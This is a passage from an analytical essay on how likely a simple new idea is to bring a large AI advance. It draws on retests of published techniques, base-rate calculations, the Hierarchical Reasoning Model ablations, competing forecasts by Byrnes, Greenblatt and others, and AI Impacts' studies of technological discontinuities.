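| R1-Distill (the starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on three benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. FastCuRL did better on the 2024 questions, but its gain on the 2025 questions wasn't significant, which suggests its developers had fitted their method to the older test. Only DeepScaleR made robust gains across the benchmarks.

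This is consistent with DeepSeek's result, because R1-Zero started from a model that had not already learned from a reasoning model. When Hochlehnert's team tested smaller models of that sort, reinforcement learning produced significant gains. One recipe raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 64.3% to 79.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, though the model's standard instruction-trained version scored 82.9%. Training on written reasoning from a stronger model also gave gains that carried over to the newer test. So reinforcement learning on checkable answers could be a large advance even though most of the published refinements to it, at least in early 2025, added little or nothing. A rumour that a lab has "a new kind of reinforcement learning" therefore means much more if the technique is an advance like R1-Zero than if it is another refinement.

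### From a passed test to a probability

Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, five of which help at scale. Their tests detect 80% of the ideas that help and wrongly pass 20% of those that don't.

| | Ideas tried | Ideas that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Really help at scale | 5 | 4 |
| Don't help at scale | 95 | 19 |
| Total | 100 | 23 |

Only 4 of the 23 apparent successes are real, or 17%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds are 5 to 95, and a passed test has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, so the posterior odds are 20 to 95. Passing the test raises the probability that an idea helps from 5% to 17%, so an idea that passes still probably doesn't help.

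If the tests found all five good ideas, the share of passing ideas that are good would rise only from 17% to 21%. If they instead wrongly passed 5% of the useless ideas rather than 20%, the share would rise to 46%. A second test of the original quality would also raise it to 46%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Repeating an experiment with the same badly tuned baseline will mostly pass the same useless ideas again.

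These numbers are invented, but the Transformer retests offer a rough check, because nearly all the retested changes had already passed their inventors' own tests. Zhao and colleagues count about five meaningful improvements among the 40-odd changes in the 2021 study, or around 12%. In their own study, 11% of the changes passed the strict test and 32% passed the looser one. So 17% is roughly right, although neither team chose its sample at random.

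An idea passed these retests if it reliably beat the baseline, even by less than a point of accuracy. A large advance requires a far bigger gain. Of the architecture changes in the two studies, mixture-of-experts is the only obvious candidate, and only if the higher estimates of its gain are right.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

An idea may fail in one respect and succeed in another. In June 2025, Sapient, a Singapore lab, published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which describes a network with only 27 million parameters. The network scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of input and output grids and apply it to a new grid. Many commercial language models, thousands of times larger, scored lower. Discussions of the paper on X drew over four million views.

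The paper attributed the result to a brain-inspired design with two modules, one that updates slowly and is meant to plan, and one that updates quickly and is meant to work out the details. Both modules sit inside an outer loop, in which the network produces a draft answer, calculates whether to stop, and if not, feeds its work back in for another round.

The organisation behind the benchmark decided to check. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives a score of 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The fall from 41% to 32% was on the high side of normal variation, but a model that had merely fitted the public puzzles might have dropped to 10% or less. The result was basically genuine. ARC Prize then ran ablations to find out what was responsible for it:

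- When the testers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 points of the original. They hadn't tuned the transformer, and it used less compute.
- Allowing the outer loop a single round of refinement added 13 points compared with none. Going from one loop to eight doubled the score.
- The loop mattered mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 loops did over 15 points better than one trained without refinement, even when both had only a single pass to answer.
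- The original model had trained on worked examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 in the evaluation. Training on examples from those 400 alone still gave 31%.

The last result means that the network mostly learned those particular puzzles and gained little general skill at solving others. This wasn't cheating, because the training data never included the test answers. But the network identifies each puzzle by a label and can't attempt a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training data.

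The hierarchy in the paper's title therefore explained little of the performance, and most of the credit belonged to an outer loop that the paper had hardly discussed. In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and a single network of two layers. Write *x* for the puzzle, *y* for the current answer, *z* for the intermediate working and *f* for the network. The model repeats one update several times:

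z ← f(z, y + x)

It then revises the answer, and starts again:

y ← f(y, z)

*Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) explains that the earlier model used a separate network for each update, but a single network was enough. The smaller model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper describing it won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

Other researchers have examined the successor just as closely. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes 10.75 points of its score to voting over 1,000 attempts at each puzzle, and finds that accuracy falls to zero when the puzzle's label is blank. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), training it took more than 48 hours on four H100 chips, well over the limit for ARC Prize's own competition. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) traces failures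 of the original model to its tendency to settle on the first stable state it reaches, whether or not that state corresponds to a correct answer, and shows that fixing this improves its scores considerably. By September 2026, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) had described a growing family of related designs.

A sceptic who dismissed the story about the brain in June 2025 was largely right, but would have been wrong to predict that nothing would come of the technique, because a simpler version did better within four months.

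ARC Prize points out that the outer loop resembles the Universal Transformer, the design that Narang and colleagues could not get to work well in 25 attempts. The idea failed a fair test on language but turned out to be useful for puzzles. A failed retest is therefore good evidence about the use the researchers tested, but weaker evidence about other uses.

It is harder to argue that recursion of this kind has been a large advance. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported in 2025 that the tiny model beat DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on these puzzles with less than 0.01% of their parameters, but that comparison soon became outdated. On ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark built from games, every leading model scored below 1% at launch. R&D World reports that OpenAI's Astra has now reached 99.9% with software that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. The recursive models have a narrower achievement,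 which is to show how much a very small network can do on puzzles with a fixed format.

### Can experts tell beforehand?

The low base rate would matter less if experts could pick out the good ideas before anyone tested them. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) describes the most direct test of this. In the experiment, 43 expert researchers each carried out a randomly assigned research idea, written either by other experts or by a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after the work.

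*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that before the ideas were tested, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. After testing, the AI's ideas scored 4.13 for effectiveness and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that was not significant. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI's ideas and by 0.63 for the human ideas.

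Part of the reason may be how the AI system chose its ideas. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ran a tournament to find the best. Selecting the most attractive of thousands of descriptions will favour ideas that look better than they are. The same could happen at a lab where hundreds of people pitch ideas and managers pick the most exciting.

The human ideas held up much better, and their average effectiveness score hardly changed. But this doesn't show that the reviewers knew which ideas would work, because the average can stay the same even if the ideas they liked do badly and the ones they disliked do well.

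Other researchers have asked whether AI models can judge research ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), a model reads about two ideas with the same goal and predicts which did better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved related papers. Special training seems to help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) finds that small models trained on past leaderboard results can match or beat much larger general ones. This suggests that descriptions of ideas contain some information about which will do better. But picking the better of two ideas is easier than what forecasters must do, since the better one may still be useless at scale.

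*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark includes only judgements in which they felt strongly confident. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would pick the preferred proposal only 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time.

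With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about 5 points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model used very little effort. The benchmark measures agreement with experts' preferences, so it doesn't measure whether the experts were right. Safety proposals may also be harder to compare than techniques for making models more capable, where everyone can at least agree on what a better score would be.

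Suppose, generously, that experts could correctly classify 77% of the ideas that help and 77% of those that don't. Their approval would have a likelihood ratio of 77/23, or about 3.3. It would raise a 5% prior to 15%, slightly less than a passed test does in the calculation above.

### Published ideas and lab ideas

There is a good case that a leading lab's ideas would fail less often. The retests cover ideas that people chose to publish, tested in fairly small models. A leading lab can choose from a much larger stock of ideas, many of them secret, and can test the best ones at several scales. It also has a strong reason to judge them accurately, because a mistake could spoil a very expensive training run. The 2021 study's finding about codebases also matters less for a lab, which develops a technique in the same software it will use for its products.

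Further testing can greatly change the odds that a promising idea is real. In the invented example, 23 ideas pass the first test and 4 of them, or 17%, are real. Suppose a lab then tries all 23 in larger models, using a stricter test that detects 80% of the real ones and wrongly passes only 5% of the others. About 3.2 real successes and 0.95 false ones remain, so an idea that passes both tests has a 77% chance of being real. It is rarely clear from rumours how far an idea has been tested, and so whether its chance is nearer 17% or 77%.

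The field's overall record also counts against extreme scepticism. In 2022, Gwern looked back over older papers in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* and recalled elaborate systems whose gains were "purely artifactual" and whole lines of research that simple scaling had made pointless. The essay still rejects comparisons with psychology's replication crisis, arguing that deep learning works and keeps improving quickly. It credits almost all of this progress to hardware and better use of it, so it defends the field more than its individual ideas.

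Outsiders can't check how well labs filter ideas, because labs don't publish their failures. Few labs would repeat their biggest training run with three seeds. Tests on small models can miss problems such as HybridNorm's instability, which appeared only when the model grew, and may also lead a lab to discard ideas whose gains increase with scale. If Dario Amodei's account of what leading labs find is right, most of the ideas that pass will be small improvements.

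## The argument that a simple idea could bring a large advance

Someone can accept that most promising ideas fail and still expect one of them to matter soon. A low success rate per idea leaves room for a large advance if researchers try enough ideas and the successful one spreads fast. People who expect this rarely lay out the whole argument, but most of them rely on some version of four premises:

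1. Neural networks tolerate flawed methods, so even a rough version of a right idea can work.
2. The chips, data, money and engineers needed to scale up whatever works are already in place.
3. Researchers have neglected many directions, because scaling up known methods pays.
4. A technique can be simple once known and still hard to find, so a good idea may exist even though nobody has found it yet.

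If all four hold, a modest idea could quickly have a large effect. That possibility is a reason to set the prior above zero, but it doesn't determine how high the prior should be.

### Flawed methods that work anyway

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, is an example of a flawed method that worked. The essayist Gwern Branwen called it "a magnificently obsolete architecture from early 2018" in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The network was small and shallow compared with what was possible. It learned only by predicting the next token in a haphazard collection of web text that would fit on a laptop. The way it divided text into tokens made arithmetic needlessly hard, and poor prompts lowered its benchmark scores. Even so, it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability that nobody had designed into it and that its much smaller predecessor, GPT-2,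 lacked.

Gwern calls this the "blessings of scale". Problems that seem to need a clever algorithm go away when the same simple network gets more data and compute. *The Scaling Hypothesis* tentatively suggests that this happens because a large network in effect contains a vast number of smaller candidate solutions. Solutions that memorise the data do well early in training, but they can't store every sum on the internet. With enough varied data, the most efficient way to predict sums is to do arithmetic. If this is right, training will make up for many design mistakes.

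Ilya Sutskever showed the same confidence when Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), asked about value functions. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take many thousands of steps before it submits an answer, and it learns nothing until something grades that answer. A value function estimates how well the model is doing before it finishes. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece can learn from it without finishing the game. Patel pointed out that, according to DeepSeek's researchers, such estimates are hard to learn for long chains of reasoning. Sutskever replied, "Sure it might be difficult, but nothing deep learning can't do."

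GPT-3 is awkward evidence for the power of new ideas, though, because scale made up for its flawed design. If enough compute makes up for a crude method, it may also make up for the lack of a better one. A new idea would then save money without making anything newly possible. Sutskever similarly told Patel that anything you can do with a value function you can also do without one, just more slowly. The speedup could still be a large advance if "more slowly" means ten times the compute.

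There are also mistakes that training doesn't fix. Very deep image networks did badly until researchers added residual connections, and Narang and colleagues never got the Universal Transformer to perform as well as the ordinary Transformer.

The most useful objection also comes from Gwern. In November 2023, when people were trying to guess what Q* was, Gwern cited Andrej Karpathy's saying that neural nets "want to work" as a warning. A badly broken approach can work well enough to mislead its developers for a long time. Ordinary software with a serious bug often crashes, whereas a network with a serious bug often trains to a mediocre score. If the correct version would reach 80% and the broken one reaches 60%, the developers see only the 60% and have no way of knowing that anything is missing. They can also be wrong about why a method works, as Sapient was when it credited its puzzle-solving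 network's results to a brain-like hierarchy.

So a partial success could be a rough version of a method that will get much better, or a broken version of one that is about to level off. The two can look alike for months. Tolerance makes early results more common and, for the same reason, weaker as evidence.

### Computers waiting for a better idea

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander expects a new paradigm to take effect quickly because of the existing stock of computers. Any leading lab willing to bet on the paradigm could soon supply enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

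Rough numbers support this. A brain may do the equivalent of about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, though nobody knows the figure precisely. In mid-2025, a training run of that size cost around $200,000. The largest runs that year used more than a thousand times as much compute. A well-funded university group could afford the smaller run, and a leading lab could afford hundreds of them. Even in 2023, Sutskever told Patel that hardware wasn't stopping him from trying any idea he wanted to.

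The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, a network that did unexpectedly well at recognising images. The field then took about seven years to develop specialised chips, convenient software, a large trained workforce and models with billions of parameters. A different family of algorithms would have much of this from the start, along with investors willing to pay for it, so it could probably advance faster.

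Alexander attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up. But ChatGPT also depended on training with human feedback, which *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists as a separate landmark. Some of the five years therefore went into finding and developing another idea, and a stock of idle computers wouldn't have sped up that work.

The bigger problem is that existing infrastructure suits existing methods. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, OpenAI kept GPT-3's outdated design mostly for convenience, because its engineers had already debugged the software around it. Old software also becomes hard to reuse. When people speculated in 2023 that OpenAI could draw on its earlier work in reinforcement learning, Gwern pointed out that the old code ran on another company's cloud, used a different programming library and trained recurrent networks, not transformers.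 Hardly any of it would run without extensive repairs, though it was only about five years old.

Continual learning would cause a different mismatch. A developer now trains one set of weights and runs identical copies for everyone. If each copy kept learning from its own customer, the copies would diverge. A reader discussing Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten noted that every company would then need its own version of the model, and would have to start again whenever the developer released a better one. A lab that trains a new model every couple of months may not find continual learning worthwhile, even if it knows how to do it.

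The mismatch matters more the further an idea is from current practice. The prompt "Let's think step by step" needed no new infrastructure, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a language model it already had. A design that replaced the transformer, or that had to learn from a robot's experience rather than from text, could use the existing buildings and most of the chips but much less of the software and data. The claim that everything is in place is therefore more accurate for modest ideas than for the new paradigms to which Alexander applies it.

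### Directions that nobody pays for

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever explained why companies might have neglected new ideas. In Sutskever's account, researchers tinkered and looked for interesting results from 2012 to 2020. Then GPT-3 and the scaling laws gave companies a recipe, which they followed until 2025. They liked it because it was a low-risk investment. They knew they would get something back from buying more data and compute, whereas hiring researchers and telling them to come up with something offers no such assurance. Sutskever thinks the recipe is becoming less effective, partly because the supply of text is finite, and that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything.

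Sutskever already held a milder version of this view in 2023. He told Patel that the existing approach would go "really, really far" but was quite likely not the form that human-level AI would take, and that the next paradigm would probably combine ideas people had already had. Such a paradigm might well look modest when described. Sutskever now runs a company that depends on research mattering more than scale, which is a reason for some caution about his later statement, though less about the 2023 one.

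*New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes the same incentive. While scaling works, leading labs don't need new paradigms and won't risk pursuing them. If scaling stops working, Alexander predicts "a few months of confusion" while the labs try proposals they already have, after which progress will resume from where it left off. He therefore expects a new paradigm mainly to continue the existing trend, and doesn't predict a sudden leap.

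A few months sounds optimistic. If the labs have 20 serious proposals and each has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. But 5% was a made-up figure for ideas that help at all when scaled up, and a replacement for the leading method has to help much more. If each proposal has a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one works falls to just under 10%. The labs would also have to recognise the one that works, which would take large experiments if its advantage showed only at scale.

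It's also debatable how neglected the alternatives are. Transformer reported in July 2026 that investors were putting billions of dollars into them. Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on a design called JEPA. A language model predicts the next piece of raw data, such as a word, while JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts that, so it can ignore irrelevant detail. A robot using Meta's version learned to move unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun wants to combine this kind of world model, which predicts what an action will lead to, with a system that acts and learns from the results. Google DeepMind is also building world models.

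Researchers have also looked hard at architectures similar to the transformer. By 2025 several rivals, such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, roughly matched it without clearly beating it. This may mean that there is little left to find among such designs, or that they all share a limitation that a different kind of idea would remove.

A lot of money doesn't guarantee that companies will try a variety of approaches. Most of the start-ups in Transformer's report are pursuing world models, reinforcement learning or both, so they may all miss the same thing. A reader on Astral Codex Ten sensibly argued that companies in a race are surely working on every avenue already, but won't put their full effort into looking for a new paradigm until scaling stalls. This is a weaker claim than saying that they neglect other approaches. It is also hard to check from outside, because there are always plenty of untried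 ideas, many of them untried because they look bad.

### Simple to state, hard to find

During the speculation about Q*, someone suggested that other companies would soon catch up if it was just a simple application of reinforcement learning to language models. Gwern disagreed, pointing out that researchers had been trying to combine the two for years. Everyone could see that taking a language model's first answer was a poor way to use it, and Sutskever had been working on self-play and mathematics since GPT-2, yet the published results had improved only slowly. The successful version might be a tiny change to an equation, but a rival would still have to discover which change, and which details kept training from becoming unstable or levelling off.

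An idea can be short to write down but slow to find. Suppose a training recipe involves 20 choices with two options each. The right recipe fits on one line, as 20 ticks and crosses, but it is one of 2^20 possible recipes, or about a million. If only the exact combination works, a blind search will take about half a million trials on average. But if each correct choice brings a visible improvement by itself, 20 comparisons are enough.

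It therefore matters whether a partly right version of the idea shows any promise. If networks tolerate flawed methods, partly right versions should show promise, and someone should have developed one into the full idea by now. One possible reason nobody has is that the idea shows its value only at large scale, as the Chinchilla correction did. Another, close to what Gwern had in mind, is that a half-right version might improve for a while and then stall, so people give up on it.

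Gwern also thought that the speed of copying would depend on how much the inventor revealed. Competitors could learn a lot from the GPT-3 paper but very little from the GPT-4 report. Gwern argued that merely knowing another lab has succeeded is not much help. Reasoning models have since provided a partial test of this. DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's o1 within months, although OpenAI had kept its training method secret. But DeepSeek already had a very strong base model, and people could use o1 and see how it behaved. So secrecy may protect a technique fairly well while outsiders have only heard rumours of it, but rather poorly once they can use a product built with it.

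Hindsight complicates this argument because an advance can look obvious once it has worked. Gwern's example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Its developers used a method now called expert iteration, in which the program searches ahead to find better moves than its network would pick unaided, then trains the network to pick those moves. As soon as it worked, people came up with a dozen earlier papers that supposedly made it obvious. Gwern compared them to a newly rich family buying an aristocratic pedigree.

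This makes past ideas look easier to find than they were. Recognizing that helps the argument, since today's undiscovered ideas may be no harder to find than those were. But past ideas also look simpler than they were, which weakens the argument. For example, "Reward the model for correct answers" is a fair summary of R1-Zero, but it leaves out the strong starting model and the engineering that made the method work. People who say that large advances have come from simple ideas are often comparing a short summary of an old idea with the full details of a new one.

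In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches how AI might come to work like the brain, addresses the obvious objection that if a far better approach existed, someone would have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear out of nowhere years after they became possible, but there are exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. Statisticians were also confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them an elegant framework.

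Byrnes's list shows that such oversights happen, though nobody was spending billions of dollars to improve suitcases, as companies are to improve AI. The other example in *Foom & Doom 1*, the Riemann hypothesis, is closer to the case of AI because a proof would bring a million-dollar prize and certain fame, yet mathematicians still hadn't found one when Byrnes wrote. Byrnes added that a hard problem can have a short solution. Byrnes also predicts that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library or a search engine. If they instead help to find missing ideas in machine learning, decades of human failure to find them will be weaker evidence about the next few years.

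Byrnes's main evidence for a missing idea is the brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm repeated. The instructions for building the cortex fit in the genome. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but none of the simulations based on them does anything very impressive. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that current AI lacks.

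The brain is good evidence that better learning is possible. Sutskever observes that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a language model's training data, yet understands what they know more deeply. The brain is weaker evidence that the better method is simple. In a reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says that the brain looks far more complicated than a language model. Greenblatt adds that although someone could explain the core of modern language models in 30 pages, reaching the current state took many years of research and development.

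### How quickly a new paradigm could mature

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that the next AI paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away. Once it starts to do anything impressive, he thinks it may need only another 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better and faster than people at figuring out nearly everything. This would take two years at most, and perhaps no time at all if a single training run reached both points. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, researchers and AI systems do millions of person-years of work to make the same progress.

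These numbers depend on two guesses. The first is that the brain's algorithm needs so little compute that someone could train a human-level system on roughly one gaming graphics card. The training would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, or a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The second is Byrnes's view that the hard part of developing a brain-like system would be over by the time it could do anything that language models can't. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but a brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did with Go, so it would look useless for most of its development. Researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

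Anyone following rumours would therefore see the decisive technique as a minor specialism until shortly before it produced a large advance. Byrnes compares it to probabilistic programming, which has a few commercial uses and some devoted fans and which nearly everyone else ignores. A lack of visible results would then be no reason to doubt an idea, but it would be no reason to believe in it either, because thousands of techniques look minor and stay that way.

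Greenblatt accepts that a new paradigm could speed up AI progress but expects there to be warning. In this view, researchers will have a weak version before a good one, and they will combine it with language models and imitation of human data because that gives results sooner. People with large clusters will also succeed before people with gaming cards. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one gaming card, someone with far more hardware should have a system that automates big parts of AI research.

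AlphaZero is a weaker precedent for Byrnes's argument than it appears. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play at Go would have taken between 30 and 300 times as much compute, if the developers had adapted the program properly to each compute budget. Before AlphaZero, chess and Go programs had taken years to pass through the range of human ability.

Byrnes has asked sceptics to name a bottleneck that would slow progress and that researchers couldn't easily fix. Greenblatt suggests efficiency. The first working version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take time. Greenblatt's guess seems better, because the Transformer and mixture-of-experts both took a long time to refine, and Byrnes's estimate depends on the first version already being close to the brain's efficiency.

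But progress could be slower than Byrnes expects and still be fast. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and ten months later reasoning models were earning gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The idea behind o1 was close to existing methods and could use existing models, and the infrastructure helps most with ideas of that kind. For a modest idea with a large effect, "quickly" might reasonably mean about a year.

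### Needed, or enough

These arguments conflate the claim that human-level AI needs at least one new idea with the claim that one new idea would be enough. Neither claim implies the other. Scaling alone might produce human-level AI, in which case a good idea would only make it arrive sooner. Or human-level AI might need five new ideas, in which case finding one would not be enough.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, bet in 2026 that someone will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), took this as an admission that scaling will not lead to human-level AI. But in the words Marcus quotes, Altman says only that a better architecture exists and would be worth looking for with AI's help. Someone who thought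 scaling would succeed could say the same. An advance of that size would be enormous, several hundredfold at large scale if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the transformer, but it still might be neither necessary nor sufficient for human-level AI.

Someone can be pessimistic about language models and still expect a new idea to bring a large advance. Early in 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, set out a "bear case" in which language models would become reliable tools for particular tasks but would not reach human-level AI. Ruthenis called all the progress since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, "window dressing". In this view, the missing breakthrough would probably come in the 2030s, from a big lab or a start-up, and might be a completely new approach or "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". Either way, Ruthenis expected it to lead to human extinction in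 less than a year by default, and put the probability of the overall picture at about 80%.

Ruthenis thought AI needed several new ideas, the last of which would take effect very fast, and based the date on a rough count of how many seemed necessary and how big they were. One reader objected that a single breakthrough might not be enough to cause such a fast advance, and others thought a year was much too short for the final stage.

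In 2026 Ruthenis substantially revised part of this, accepting that larger models are better at almost everything, including skills that are hard to measure. Ruthenis's diagnosis stayed much the same, that current methods need far too much data and learn the shallowest version of a skill that fits the data. Ruthenis thought AI on the current path would take perhaps five years or more to become capable of wiping out humanity. The bear case's description of what language models would fail to do has held up worst. Its claim about a slight tweak hasn't been tested, because nobody has identified the tweak.

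Alexander's estimate also depends on this distinction. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives odds of 25% within three years and 50% within nine for a single advance as big as the transformer. If human-level AI requires two such advances, and each has those odds independently, the chance of both is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, within three years and 25% within nine. If it requires three, the chance is under 2% within three years and about 13% within nine.

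Real ideas aren't independent. One success attracts money and people, and may make the next easier to find, so these figures are probably too low if one accepts the starting odds. On the other hand, LeCun's programme, according to Transformer, combines a bet on world models with a separate bet on learning by trial and error. A breakthrough in world models could be important and easy to describe, but human-level AI might still require progress in trial-and-error learning.

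## Steady trends and sudden jumps

People who expect a new idea to change AI quickly often picture a *discontinuity*, a sudden jump in progress far ahead of the earlier trend on a stated measure. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, expresses the size of a discontinuity in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

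The same invention can be a huge jump on one measure and no jump on another. The comparisons below come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), which summarises the same project.

| Development | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years ahead |
| Nuclear weapons | Cost-effectiveness | No clear progress |
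| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a 140-character message | About 2,000 years ahead |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a message over about 1,400 words | Slower than a ship |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size, if earlier ships grew exponentially | About 400 years ahead |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size, if earlier ships grew hyperbolically | 11 to 13 years ahead |

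The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Whether it was centuries ahead of the trend depends on which curve is used to describe the trend. The size of warships had been growing at an increasing rate, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a particular date, fits it well. On that curve, ships would have reached unlimited size in the late 1860s, so the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, couldn't have been very far ahead.

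Readers of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, had the same argument about GPT-3. Some called the model a textbook case of continuous progress because its prediction error roughly matched OpenAI's scaling law. Another pointed out that GPT-3 could still have been a jump in reasoning or in writing code.

Progress could be both steady and sudden, because a smooth improvement in one measure can produce an abrupt improvement in another. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it finishes 12% of the time, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%.

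### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made sudden jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. Its researchers ended up with 38 trends. They called a discontinuity large if it equaled at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if the new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

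Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and a superconductor found in 1987. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

These figures are probably too high for technology in general, since the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this problem by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. It counts 12 of them (24%) as having a big discontinuity and guesses that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which gives 8%. AI Impacts' earlier work gives the guess some support, having found large, robust jumps in three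 of the eight technologies it had already studied. But one person made the judgements, mostly after reading the Wikipedia entries, and the essay acknowledges that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many.

AI Impacts also looked at two AI trends and found no discontinuity of more than ten years in either. In image recognition, AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, which was very short. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

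But ten years of progress is a high threshold in a field that moves as fast as AI. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year, as Bengio and colleagues report, a tenfold gain equals only 1.3 to 3.3 years of progress. Even a gain of several hundredfold, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the Transformer at large scale, would equal less than ten years. AI could therefore have repeated large advances without any of them counting as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' method.

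A reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* made the more basic objection that, with enough hindsight and archival work, almost any development looks continuous to somebody. A few specialists may have watched a number rise for years without knowing that it would matter, while everyone else was taken by surprise. The reader asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. Forecasters outside a lab are in a somewhat similar position, because they see only the points that the lab releases from an internal graph that may be perfectly smooth.

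### Does a worse version come first?

The best-known argument about jumps in AI is between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They mainly debated how suddenly AI might become more capable than people, but much of what they said applies to any new technique.

Christiano argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that one would also be very valuable and people would have strong reason to build it. Big jumps happen mostly in technologies that few people have been working on. When many people work on a technology, they find the easy improvements early, and each later improvement is small compared with what they already have.

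Christiano's example is Go, where programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of handicap, per year since 1980, and a single programmer could produce the best one. Then DeepMind put a large team and much more computing power into the game. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's best program was five or six years ahead of the trend, then settled on about ten. Yudkowsky worried that somebody might have chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made the graph of progress look smooth. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before DeepMind's program existed.

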